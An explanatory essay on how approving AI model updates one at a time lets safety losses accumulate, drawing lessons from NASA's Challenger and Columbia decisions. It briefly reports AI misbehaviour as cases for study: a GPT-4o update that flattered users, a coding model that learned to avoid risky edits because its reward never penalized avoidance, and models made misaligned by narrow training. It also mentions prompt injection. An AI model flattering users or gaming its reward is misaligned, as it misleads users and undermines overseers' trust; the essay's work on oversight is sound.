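# Approving AI updates one at a time: normalization of deviance and how reviewers can resist accumulated change

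## How AI updates are approved and how small changes add up

Companies that operate large AI models keep changing them after release. They train the model further, rewrite its instructions, connect it to new tools, and replace it with a successor every few months or, in at least one product, several times a day. Before a new version goes out, a reviewer usually compares it with the version already in use and approves it if it is better, or at least not much worse. Under this practice, previous-version review, a series of approvals can make a system very different from the original, although nobody ever approved the total change. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found an organizational form of this weakness at NASA in the years before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and named it normalization of deviance. An organization comes to treat departures from its own standard as normal because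 it judges each one against the last one it accepted.

### What changes in a deployed system

A new model is only one kind of update. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts the changes that companies make after release into three layers. Changes at the model layer alter the weights, the billions of numbers set during training that determine what the model produces. Further training alters them, and so does compressing the model to make it cheaper to run. The system layer consists of what the operator puts around the model, including the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation), filters that block some requests, documents and tools the model can use, rules for routing requests between models, and memory of a user's earlier conversations. At the surface layer, the same named model may behave differently in a chat product and through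 the API, the interface that other companies' software calls.

Changes outside the weights can matter as much as retraining. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the safety document released with the model in September, reports a harmless response rate, which is the share of harmful test requests to which the model gave no help towards the harm. The rate was 94.67% without a system prompt and 99.53% in Anthropic's own chat product, which had one. The weights were the same, and the difference is about twice the gap between Fable 5.1 and the best of its recent predecessors when all ran without a system prompt.

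Retraining can alter behaviour unrelated to its purpose. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, uses the word disposition for a model's stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting correction, and collects cases in which a narrow change in training shifted them. In one, researchers trained a model to write insecure code and found it misaligned on unrelated questions. Kaplan also trained a small open model on medical advice, up to three quarters of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, its answers looked like those of a model trained only on sound advice. With reasoning switched off, the same weights gave worse answers, and the answers were worse when more of the training advice was harmful. An operator who shortens the reasoning to save money could therefore expose a shift introduced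 several updates earlier. The experiment used one small model and deliberately harmful data, so it shows that this can happen but gives little indication of how often.

Many changes to AI models come without a change of name. Abraham and Bucknall call a change silent if it materially affects what users see and the provider doesn't disclose it. Disclosed changes can also come under the same name. The identifier "deepseek-chat", which customers of the Chinese developer DeepSeek put in their software, referred to a succession of models across ten documented releases in nineteen months. Eight of the nine providers Abraham and Bucknall examined keep a public log of changes, but only two flag the changes relevant to safety. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had models act as an investor and judge startup pitches that differed only in the founder's name and university. One model still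 had its 2025 identifier a year later and still preferred founders from elite universities, but the preference had shrunk to about four fifths of its earlier size, so the figure in the audit report was out of date.

### The release review and its usual comparison

In May 2025, OpenAI described its review process in detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, after having to withdraw a GPT-4o update that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. A candidate model first went through an evaluation suite, a set of tests with rules and scoring models for grading the answers. Experienced staff also spent time talking to it. Safety tests, mostly about malicious use, could block a launch. Finally, a small number of users received the new model in an A/B test, and OpenAI compared their ratings and habits with those of users who still had the old one.

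By design, an A/B test has the reviewer judge the new version against the one in use. Published safety claims often make the same kind of comparison. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI called the model better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine providers publish safety comparisons between versions. Outside readers also come to focus on what changed. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) begins a review of Anthropic's November release by explaining that, after so many system cards, the focus is on what is new.

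There are good reasons to compare an update with the version in use. That version is still running, so a reviewer can put the same questions to both on the same day. Older versions may no longer be available. Within a year, providers had retired two of the four models that Facchini audited in September 2025 and withdrawn a third from the access route used for the audit. Users have also built their habits and software around the current version, so they will complain if the update does worse. Finally, two neighbouring versions differ in fewer ways than two distant ones, which makes it easier to find the cause of a regression.

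Few reviews rely on this comparison alone. Anthropic also tests its models against fixed thresholds for catastrophic risk, and each system card discusses how the new model changes the assessment in the company's latest general risk report. But when a reviewer asks only whether a measure has become much worse, someone has to decide how large a change counts as "much worse."

### How accepted losses add up

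The margin is the largest drop in a measure that a reviewer accepts in one comparison. Suppose the measure is the percentage of dangerous requests a model refuses, and the margin is 2 points. The first version scores 95, and each new version scores 1.5 points lower than the one before.

| Release | Score | Loss against the version in use | Loss against the first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 95.0 | – | – |
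| 1 | 93.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 92.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 90.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 89.0 | 1.5 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 87.5 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| 6 | 86.0 | 1.5 | 9.0 |
| 7 | 84.5 | 1.5 | 10.5 |
| 8 | 83.0 | 1.5 | 12.0 |

All eight releases pass, but the total loss is 12 points. No reviewer approved a loss that large. The model used to comply with 5 in 100 dangerous requests and now complies with 17. The reviewers measured and applied their rule correctly each time, but a margin of *m* points per release permits a loss of up to *n* × *m* points over *n* releases, which here is 16 points.

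The right-hand column shows the cumulative drift, which is the total change since a fixed baseline (a reference version that stays the same across many updates). If reviewers had compared each release with the first version, using the same 2-point margin, they would have rejected the second release. An absolute floor, or fixed minimum score, would also have helped, though later. A floor of 85 would have let six releases through and stopped the seventh. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) advises companies that build on someone else's model to write down such floors, for example a 95% pass rate on tests of generated code, and to hold back any update that falls short.

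The table assumes that every loss points the same way. If each release instead moved the score 1.5 points up or down at random, the typical distance from the start after eight releases would be 1.5 × √8, about 4.2 points, and as likely a gain as a loss. Comparisons between neighbours cannot tell these situations apart. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, proposes to measure an update by the share of requests on which two consecutive versions choose a different outcome, such as answering, abstaining or passing the request to a human:

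D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

Here gₜ(x) is the outcome that version *t* chooses for request *x*. If D is 2% for each of eight updates, the first and last versions may disagree on as many as 16% of requests, or on none if later updates reversed the earlier changes.

How far small changes add up depends largely on whether something keeps pushing them in the same direction, as often happens in AI training. The coding company Cursor retrains its Composer model on users' reactions and can release a new checkpoint (a saved state of the model) every five hours, after a check for regressions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. The scoring never reversed this incentive, so the model would have kept making fewer edits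 if monitoring had not caught the problem. Trade-offs can also push changes in one direction. Everybody sees the gain from a faster or cheaper version, and a small loss of quality within the allowed margin seems acceptable each time.

Anthropic's harmless response rates come close to a real example of the pattern in the table. Without a system prompt, the rates in order of release were 96.94% for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, 96.67% for Sonnet 5, 96.34% for Opus 5 and 94.67% for Fable 5.1 in September. The drops were 0.27, 0.33 and 1.67 points, so each would pass a hypothetical 2-point margin, but the total drop of 2.27 points would fail. The comparison is imperfect because these models differ in size and price and are not successive updates of one model. The last figure also has an uncertainty of 0.73 points, and Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 are level in the company's chat product. Anthropic reran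 the older models and printed all the results side by side, so readers can add up the drops themselves, but in its commentary it gives a size only for the gap to "our last model release".

### What can move unnoticed

In the worked example, only the reference version changed. In previous-version review, it changes automatically with every approval. A procedure can also require the change. *Recursive Governance* (2026), a framework for supervising AI agents, requires the operator to discard the recorded pattern of normal behaviour whenever the provider releases a new model, and to build another from that model. This sensibly avoids the false alarms that the old record would cause, but it also makes the new model's habits the definition of normal. Re-basing is the deliberate alternative, in which a reviewer replaces the fixed baseline with a newer version and states why. The choice of reference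 can determine whether a model looks better or worse. In Anthropic's behavioural audit, Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1 but fewer safeguards, did slightly worse than Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour but better than Mythos 5.

Developers also change the tests. They replace questions that have become too easy, fix faulty ones, and upgrade the judge model, the AI model that scores another model's answers. Scores then change even though the models have not. When Anthropic updated its version of a virology test, Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic considers these differences too small to indicate anything about dangerous capability, and it is probably right, but a shift of that size could hide or look like several of the small losses in the table.

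The third thing that can shift is what people will tolerate, and Vaughan's term applies here in its full sense. A margin of 2 points becomes 3 because the last few releases came close to the limit and nothing bad followed. Verbal scales make such shifts even easier. In June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rated the model's alignment risk "very low", though higher than for previous Sonnet models. In September the company assessed the risk of catastrophic harm as "low" and released Fable 5.1. It announced this change and attributed it to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity testing, but a reader who knew only that both models had been released could not have distinguished it from an unannounced one.

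### Drift, faults and intended changes

Users who complain that a model has become worse may be describing different kinds of events. In the spring of 2026, many users said this of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes. In March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning, knowing that this would slightly reduce intelligence and greatly reduce waiting. It reversed this intended change when users objected. Later that month, a change meant to clear old reasoning from idle sessions just once had a bug that cleared it on every turn. In April, after weeks of testing had found no regression, Anthropic added an instruction to keep answers short, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one of them.

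The combined effect looked like a general decline, and Anthropic at first had trouble distinguishing the reports from normal variation in feedback. But the first two changes were gone before the third arrived, and undoing each one fixed its part of the problem, so this was not cumulative drift in the table's sense. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o was also a sudden fault, caused by several changes that had each looked beneficial until the company combined them in a single update. Going back one version fixed it. By contrast, after eight releases of slow loss, going back one version recovers only 1.5 of the 12 points lost.

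Gradual change should give reviewers warning and time to act, but the review process may cause them to miss the warning. In the table, the total loss passes the margin at the second release, with six still to come. Eight releases take about ten months at Anthropic's average pace between June and November, when it published *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). That is ample time to act, but at one checkpoint every five hours, eight take only forty hours. Reviewers record each loss as a pass and compare the next release with the lower level, so the evidence of decline becomes the standard for later releases. OpenAI's case shows how easily a review can discount a warning even within one release. Some of its expert testers said that the new model felt slightly off, but the test scores and users' ratings were good, and the company launched it.

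## What the Challenger and Columbia investigations found

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, and Columbia broke apart while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003. Each accident killed all seven crew members. In both cases NASA had known for years that a part was not behaving as designed, and had repeatedly reviewed the problem and accepted it for flight. The main records of these decisions are the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003).

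### The booster joint before 1985

The contractor Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters from steel segments, which crews stacked at the launch site. Two rubber O-rings, the second a backup for the first, sealed each joint between segments (a field joint), and a layer of putty shielded the rings from the burning fuel. Another pair sealed the joint at the nozzle. Hot gas was never supposed to touch any of these rings. NASA also required that a mission could still end safely after one failure in a system of this kind.

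In 1977, before any shuttle flew, engineers filled a booster case with pressurized water and found that, contrary to the design, the metal parts of the joint bent away from each other, which loosened the rings just when they had to seal. Thiokol did not expect this to cause significant problems. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. He also drafted two memos, in 1978 and 1979, that his branch chief signed. The first warned of catastrophic failure, and the Rogers Commission found no reply to either.

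Hot gas first damaged an O-ring in flight in November 1981, on the shuttle's second mission, when it eroded a primary ring to a depth of 0.053 inches (1.3 mm). Before every launch, the contractor, Marshall, the shuttle programme and finally NASA headquarters held Flight Readiness Reviews. Nobody raised the erosion at the top-level review for the next flight, and Marshall did not enter it in its problem-tracking system.

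In February 1984, flight 41-B came back with erosion in both a field joint and a nozzle joint. This time Thiokol filed a problem report and argued for flying. It calculated that gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and in a laboratory test a ring with 0.095 inches cut away had still sealed. NASA headquarters accepted the argument in March. The permitted erosion had gone from nothing to 0.090 inches, with a safety margin of about 5%.

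The reviewers could partly explain the damage. Before launch, technicians forced air between the rings to check for leaks. The air blew holes in the putty, and at ignition jets of hot gas came through them. Thiokol and NASA had raised the air pressure because putty could hide a leaking ring at lower pressures. As they raised it on the nozzle joint from 50 to 100 and then to 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88%. Both organizations knew that the check could cause erosion, but they kept the higher pressure to be sure that the rings sealed.

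The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that NASA raised the joint to Criticality 1 and later demoted it to 1R, but the documents that the Rogers Commission collected show no formal demotion. In the scheme that the Commission describes, a part is Criticality 1 if its failure would destroy the vehicle or kill the crew, and 1R if a redundant part would have to fail as well. NASA listed the joint as 1R in 1980, although, according to the same entry, nobody could verify the backup ring once pressure passed about 40% of the maximum. After further tests, Marshall moved the joint to Criticality 1 in December 1982, and it stayed there. NASA waived the redundancy requirement in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch.

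Yet managers still believed that the second O-ring would work in all but the worst cases, and several tracking documents at Thiokol and Marshall still used the label 1-R. So people treated the joint as less critical than its formal rating, and no reviewer ever had to defend doing so.

### From the cold launch to the last teleconference

Flight 51-C launched on 24 January 1985 after three exceptionally cold nights. Its joints were at 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature so far. Hot gas had blown past the primary O-ring in two field joints before the ring sealed, and in one of them the heat had reached the backup ring for the first time. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who inspected the hardware, found the grease between the rings as black as coal.

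Vaughan described the O-ring decisions as a repeating cycle of five steps: a signal of danger, an official act acknowledging it, a review of the evidence, an official act accepting the risk, and another flight. A complete cycle took place in the weeks after 51-C, with the blackened grease as the signal. On 31 January Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster project manager, acknowledged it in an urgent message ordering that the next readiness review cover every earlier case of erosion and the reasons for accepting it. In its review, Thiokol then named temperature as a factor for the first time. The company concluded that cold made blow-by more likely and that the next flight might show the same damage. It called the condition undesirable but acceptable.

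The version of this analysis that reached headquarters on 21 February had been cut from 18 pages to one and did not mention temperature. It justified the risk by "limited exposure and redundancy" and cited the March 1984 review as its authority. The shuttle flew again in April. An acceptance given for erosion in two joints now covered gas blowing past a ring, and it relied on redundancy that NASA had officially ruled out in 1982.

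Thiokol tested how fast a squeezed O-ring springs back when the metal moves away. At 100°F the ring kept contact, at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. In a real joint, the backup ring could be relied on only for the first 0.17 seconds after ignition.

In June 1985, engineers took apart a nozzle joint from an April flight. The primary ring had never sealed and had eroded by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the predicted maximum, and the backup ring had begun to erode. Mulloy imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar to flight until engineers had resolved the problem or shown why it would not recur. He then waived it for six flights in a row. He reasoned that the old leak check at 100 pounds per square inch had missed a faulty ring, and that checks at 200 would catch the next one. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, argued to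 him that if the prediction had failed for the nozzle joint, the similar prediction for the field joints was also suspect.

The depth of erosion in the field joints did not grow steadily. The deepest erosion found there was also the first, in 1981, and Mulloy told the Commission that a ring would survive more than twice as much. A reviewer who watched only that depth would have missed the worsening trend, which appeared in how many flights had damage, whether gas got past the first ring, and whether it reached the second.

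Some engineers no longer accepted the situation. On 31 July Boisjoly warned Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, that a field joint might fail in the same way and kill the crew. Thiokol set up a task force, but its members complained of obstruction. In December the company asked NASA to close the problem reports, although the repair was still in early tests. Thiokol's Brian Russell said Marshall had requested this because the reports had been open for more than six months. Marshall's system recorded the problem as closed on 23 January 1986, five days before the launch.

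Mulloy called the entry a clerical error and said it was why the constraint did not come up in Challenger's readiness review. The dates fit this explanation poorly, because headquarters held its review on 15 January, before the entry was made. However, the system had shown Thiokol's request for closure since 18 December.

On the evening of 27 January, 34 people at Thiokol, Marshall and Kennedy Space Center joined a teleconference about the launch, for which the forecast temperature was about 26°F. Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F. They also based their limit on past flights, because 53°F was the temperature of 51-C, the flight with the worst blow-by. Mulloy disputed their reading of the data. His colleague George Hardy said he was appalled by the recommendation, though he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's people then left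 the line for half an hour. Jerry Mason, Thiokol's senior manager on the call, asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the managers reversed the recommendation.

Lund later told the Rogers Commission that Thiokol had always had to prove to Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that evening it had tried to prove that it was not ready. Boisjoly could not prove this because, when others asked him to quantify his concern, he had no data beyond what he had already shown. The next morning a joint in the right booster leaked, and the Commission traced the loss of the shuttle to that leak.

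### Foam that should have stayed on the tank

Insulating foam covered the shuttle's external tank, which held very cold fuel. NASA's specification allowed no debris from the tank's critical zone, apart from ordinary wear by heat, because even a thumbnail could mark the orbiter's heat shield. Debris came off anyway on the first flight, in 1981, and the damage forced NASA to replace more than 300 tiles. Foam kept coming off, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found pictures of it on 65 of the 79 missions that had usable images.

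Some of the biggest pieces came from the left bipod ramp, a block of foam that workers shaped by hand around a strut connecting the tank to the orbiter. Cameras showed foam loss from this ramp on seven of the 72 flights with good enough pictures, or about 10%. After the first loss, in 1983, NASA opened an In-Flight Anomaly, a status that required someone to fix the problem or prove it harmless before the next launch. Managers closed it once technicians had repaired the tiles, and the documents didn't mention any correction to the foam. After a second loss, in 1990, engineers drilled small holes in the foam to let trapped gas escape. After a third, in 1992, one NASA office closed its anomaly by calling the damage an accepted risk, which implies a real threat, while another said the loss was not a safety issue. Two more losses, in 1992 and 1994, went unnoticed until after the Columbia accident.

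In 1992 the shuttle flew for the first time with a foam anomaly still open. From 1993, managers closed foam anomalies as "in-family", meaning that NASA had seen, analysed and understood the problem before. NASA had introduced the category after Challenger so that unfamiliar problems would get more attention. As a result, familiar problems got less, even when they violated the specification.

On 7 October 2002, during flight STS-112, a 4 by 5 by 12 inch piece of the bipod ramp struck one of the boosters. NASA's photo analysts recommended classifying the loss as an In-Flight Anomaly, as every earlier known bipod loss had been. Managers instead assigned the tank project an "action" to find the cause, which did not hold up the next launch. The deadline was already set for after that launch, and managers later moved it to after the following launch, Columbia's.

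At the readiness review on 31 October, the tank project argued that more than 100 tanks had flown with only three documented bipod foam losses, none of which had endangered an orbiter. It also falsely claimed that the ramp's design had not changed. NASA's safety office calculated a 99% chance of no further loss from that area, but its calculation left out three known cases. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later estimated one loss in ten flights. At that rate, the chance of at least one more loss in the two flights before the deadline was about 19%, compared with 2% using the safety office's figure.

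The readiness documents for Columbia's flight did not discuss the foam, because programme rules did not require it for a problem classified only as an "action". On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after launch, a piece of the bipod ramp hit the left wing and, according to the Board's summary published by Spaceflight Now, broke through the heat protection on its leading edge. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit. Managers first wanted them to show a "mandatory need", which they could do only with the pictures. Like the Thiokol engineers in 1986, they had to prove danger to people who had already classified the problem as harmless.

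### How one acceptance supported the next

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that the problems behind the two accidents had developed in the same way. In both cases, the first incident violated the design rules, and engineers decided that the vehicle could tolerate it. They then took later incidents as confirmation that the design was behaving as predicted. The Board compared NASA's record of past flights to an elastic waistband that stretched to fit each larger deviation.

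Part of the problem was that a safe landing proves only that a particular piece of damage, in one place on one day, was survivable. In 1988 debris knocked a tile off Atlantis and exposed the metal beneath. The damage happened to be over a thick aluminium plate that held an antenna, and the mission's commander later said that without the plate the orbiter might have burned through. NASA changed the booster material that had come loose, which was not foam, and closed the case before the next flight. The safe return could still count as a success in the flight record, although it had depended on where the tile was.

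Engineers also treated a description of the damage as an explanation. They knew that gas came through holes in the putty and that foam came off the ramp, but according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board they never understood why. NASA had made holes in the foam on the theory that trapped gas was causing the loss, but the Board's experiments suggested other mechanisms. Without a tested explanation, nobody could say how bad the next case might be, so reviewers used the worst case so far as a guide.

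They also looked at incidents one at a time, and the incidents did not get steadily worse. Vaughan's *System Effects* distinguishes mixed signals, in which flights with little or no damage follow a damaged one and seem to show that a fix has worked, from weak signals, which engineers dismiss because the circumstances seem unlikely to recur. Thiokol, for example, regarded the cold of January 1985 as the worst temperature change in Florida's history and so unlikely to recur. Other signals came so often that they became routine. Even after Challenger, NASA had no systematic procedure for spotting trends across flights, and the Board was surprised by how long the agency took to assemble trend data on request.

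The readiness reviews included people from outside the project, who might have broken the sequence, but they depended on the project's own engineers for data and analysis, and each level passed a shorter version upward. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, meaning that the organization's layers obscure how serious a problem is even if nobody conceals anything. A congressional committee found in 1986 that the reviews had worked as designed and could not be expected to stop a flight over a flaw that project managers had already accepted. NASA grounded the shuttle, sometimes for months, for faults that plainly threatened it, but because of schedule and budget pressure it would not delay flights to study ambiguous faults that the shuttle seemed to tolerate.

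The Board's agreement with Vaughan is weaker evidence than it may appear, because she worked on its staff as a researcher and writer and the Board drew on her earlier book. The underlying documents are better evidence. The single page in NASA's February 1985 headquarters review cited an earlier acceptance as justification, and the October 2002 foam slides similarly cited 112 flights without serious damage.

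### Whether managers knowingly gambled

The Rogers Commission judged the people involved more harshly. It found that NASA and Thiokol had accepted escalating risk apparently because they "got away with it last time". It quoted one of its members, the physicist Richard Feynman, who called the decisions "a kind of Russian roulette". According to *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, the Commission's view was that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous, and failed to tell their superiors.

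Vaughan rejects the idea that middle managers hid bad news. She argues that everyone at NASA knew about the erosion and the foam, and that the question is how they defined the risk. They had followed the rules and held the reviews, so they believed they had done everything possible for safety. NASA also stopped flying for other faults, which counts against plain recklessness. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board agreed with her and answered Feynman directly. It argued that his comparison to Russian roulette is possible only in hindsight, because a man playing the game knows that he may die, whereas NASA's staff assessed one launch at a time and found each decision correct.

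The testimony doesn't wholly support Vaughan's claim that everyone knew. NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, said he would have insisted on a new design if he had known in 1982 that the seal had no reliable backup. The chief astronaut, John Young, called it "the secret seal". But a headquarters official had signed the 1983 waiver, and Thiokol and Marshall briefed headquarters in detail in August 1985. They listed the damage and called the weak backup seal in the field joint the most critical problem, but still concluded that flying was safe. The Rogers Commission considered that briefing detailed enough to require corrective action before the next flight.

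Structural secrecy explains the launch constraint less well. NASA's rules required Marshall to report it to the shuttle programme's managers, but the Commission found no mention of the constraint or its waivers in any readiness briefing. By then Boisjoly had also warned in writing that the crew could be lost. Vaughan's account is therefore most convincing for the years up to early 1985. The case for individual blame is stronger for the six months before the accident, even though Mulloy and others seem to have sincerely believed they had a margin of safety.

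But Feynman also criticized the inference that a safe flight lowers the risk of the next one and allows a lower standard. The Board's reply about what people believed does not answer that criticism, and the Board made the same point itself in its finding about the elastic waistband.

### What all the flights together would have shown

Another part of the Challenger case depends less on hindsight. In the teleconference of 27 January, participants discussed the seven flights that had suffered field-joint damage, at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F. The coldest flight had three incidents, but one of the warmest had two, so temperature seemed to make little difference. Participants left out the flights without damage because they thought those flights added no information.

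In a 1989 paper, the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley restored the undamaged flights to the graph of damage against temperature. Cherry reprints the paper's introduction and both graphs in *Challenger*. The first graph shows only the damaged flights, as seven points that form a rough U. The second adds the undamaged flights, which fill the warm end of the scale, with none at the cold end. Cherry adds that even the incomplete graph might have led people to the right answer if the warmest damaged flight had suffered one incident instead of two.

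Counting flights is enough to show that damage was more common in the cold. NASA had recovered the boosters from 23 flights before Challenger. All four flights at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the 19 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, any four of the 23 flights would have been equally likely to be the coldest four. Only 35 of the 8,855 possible sets of four consist entirely of damaged flights, so the chance that the coldest four would all have damage would have been about 1 in 250.

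How much damage to expect at 31°F, the joint temperature predicted for the launch, is a harder question. A committee that audited NASA's risk methods after the accident had already tried to answer it in 1988, in the Committee on Shuttle Criticality Review and Hazard Analysis Audit's *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure*. It fitted a logistic regression, a curve that turns temperature into a probability between 0 and 1, to the record of erosion in the field joints. At the leak-check pressure used for Challenger, the probability *p* that the primary ring in a given joint erodes at temperature *t* (in °F) is:

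p = 1 / (1 + e^−(8.3 − 0.17t))

Each shuttle had six field joints, so six times *p* is the number of eroded rings to expect on a flight.

| Joint temperature | Probability of erosion per joint | Expected eroded rings out of six |
|---|---|---|
| 70°F | 0.03 | 0.2 |
| 60°F | 0.13 | 0.8 |
| 53°F | 0.33 | 2.0 |
| 31°F | 0.95 | 5.7 |

Flight 51-C, at 53°F, did have two eroded rings, though it was one of the flights used to fit the curve. Temperature had a statistically significant effect, but leak-check pressure did not. The pressure result surprised the committee because the Rogers Commission had cited blow holes from high-pressure checks as a cause of erosion. For both field and nozzle joints, gas had blown past about 29% of the eroded primary rings. Multiplying this rate by the probability of erosion at 31°F gives a 0.28 probability per joint that the primary ring would both erode and let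 gas through. If the six joints behave independently, as the committee assumed for erosion, there is an 86% chance that this would happen in at least one of them. The crew's survival would then have depended on a backup ring that NASA no longer officially counted on.

These figures come from extending the curve 22 degrees below the coldest flight on record. The committee's 90% interval for the probability of erosion at 31°F ran from about 0.5 to 1. No backup ring had ever failed in flight, so the probability of that failure could not be estimated from past failures. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley nevertheless estimated the probability of catastrophic failure of a field joint as at least 13% at 31°F, and about 2% if NASA had waited for 60°F.

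The records of all 23 flights were available before the launch. Analyzing them could have answered the objection that temperature made no difference, though no analysis could have given Thiokol's engineers the proof of failure demanded of them at the meeting.

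## Where the shuttle comparison fits AI updates and where it fails

Writers on AI have used Vaughan's term for several habits, some of which have little to do with approving new versions. In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied it to companies' growing trust in model outputs. He argues that models don't reliably follow instructions, least of all when an attacker is involved, yet companies let their outputs trigger consequential actions. Usually nothing goes wrong, so people relax or drop human checks and mistake the absence of a successful attack for security. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, discussed Rehberger's essay because it related to his long-standing worry about prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document that a model will read. He wondered whether anyone would care about the problem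 before an attack did expensive, well-publicized harm.

Rehberger's case is about people checking a model less, which can happen even if the model stays the same, whereas in a chain of version approvals the model changes and people may check it as carefully as ever. The two problems need separate records, but their effects multiply. Suppose an AI agent attempts a harmful action in 1% of tasks and its users catch nine out of ten of these attempts. One task in 1,000 then ends in harm. Some updates later, the agent attempts a harmful action in 2% of tasks, and its users, who have seen few problems, catch only half. Harm now occurs in one task in 100, a tenfold increase, but a comparison of model scores shows only that the rate of attempted harmful actions has doubled.

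In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) apply the term to the companies that build the most advanced models. They trace four mechanisms through the Challenger accident, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and argue that all four now operate at AI developers. The mechanisms are pressure to deliver, past success taken as proof of safety, structural secrecy, and oversight that loses its independence.

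The 737 MAX is the case that most resembles an AI update. Boeing fitted larger engines to the existing 737 and had the new plane certified as a variant, which spared airlines costly simulator training. The engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added MCAS, software that pushed the nose down in the rare cases when it pitched up steeply. During development, Boeing gave MCAS more authority and let it rely on a single sensor. Each change came with an assessment that it was acceptable. In 2018 and 2019, faulty sensor data caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly on two aircraft, and both crashed. Certification as a variant is a form of previous-version review, and Boeing's own employees did much of the reviewing on the regulator's behalf.

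### What carries over

The shuttle flew 24 times in less than five years before Challenger, and AI developers review releases at least as often. They also work under schedule pressure, though theirs comes from competitors. Barkett and colleagues believe that the burden of proof has shifted as it did at NASA, so that people who want to delay a release must show that it is dangerous. They support this mainly with general works on AI races, which offer little evidence of what happened in any particular release meeting. OpenAI's account of its flattering GPT-4o update is better evidence. The testers who felt that something was off had only an impression to set against good scores, much as Boisjoly had no new data to answer Mulloy's objections.

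Treating survival as safety carries over too, with a complication. A run of successes is evidence, but people overrate it. If something has gone right *n* times in a row, the highest failure probability *p* that remains plausible, at the usual 95% confidence level, satisfies:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For the 24 flights before Challenger, *p* is about 12%. An AI company can have far more evidence about harms that occur in individual conversations, because a popular model holds millions of them. If three million conversations pass without a certain kind of harm, that puts its rate below about one in a million, provided that somebody would have noticed the harm. But some failures affect a whole release, such as a flaw that lets an attacker take over every copy, so each release counts as a single trial. After eight releases without such a failure, its probability could still be as high as 31% per release.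 This calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant, which is doubtful when the model keeps changing.

NASA's engineers could describe the erosion in detail without understanding its cause, and AI developers are often in the same position. Researchers who trained a model on insecure code could measure how badly it then behaved on unrelated questions, but a reviewer cannot use that measurement to predict how far the effects of the next narrow change in training will spread. Barkett and colleagues add that an engineer could at least inspect an O-ring and measure the damage, whereas it is often unclear whether a model's odd behaviour is an anomaly.

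### What is different about AI updates

NASA had written requirements that hot gas must not reach the O-rings and that foam must not come off the critical part of the tank. Few AI dispositions have such a requirement. A company can set a minimum refusal rate, and Anthropic has fixed thresholds for catastrophic risk, but specifying how much a model may flatter, or how readily it should admit a mistake, is much harder. Strictly speaking, then, there is often no deviance to normalize. *Drift into Failure, an obsolete Construct* (2018) makes a related objection, criticizing drift theories in general for assuming that people have violated an optimum defined in advance.

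Where no mature standard exists, Barkett and colleagues point out, industry practice becomes the baseline. A reviewer checking a model for flattery may have only the last version to compare it with, which makes accumulated acceptance more likely and harder for an investigator to prove afterwards. NASA's case also shows that a written requirement does little when the organization keeps waiving it.

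Nobody at NASA wanted the O-rings to erode, whereas AI developers often change a model's behaviour on purpose, for instance by training it to stop refusing harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. If the overall refusal rate then falls, the drop may be the intended improvement, or it may include a loss of caution that nobody wanted. Reviewers can explain almost any shift as a harmless result of the intended change, and this too makes them more likely to accept a series of shifts that add up. A team can limit the problem by stating before the tests which measures should move and by how much. The reviewer can then treat any other movement as unexplained.

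The best reason to expect less normalization of deviance in AI than at NASA is that AI companies can keep old versions. NASA could not fly the January 1985 mission again with the same joints. A company that has kept a model's weights, system prompt and tools can ask a version from two years ago today's questions and measure the cumulative drift directly. It can also put the old version back into service. This only helps if companies keep the old versions and run them. Being able to reverse an update might also make reviewers more lenient, since an approval they can easily undo seems to need less scrutiny.

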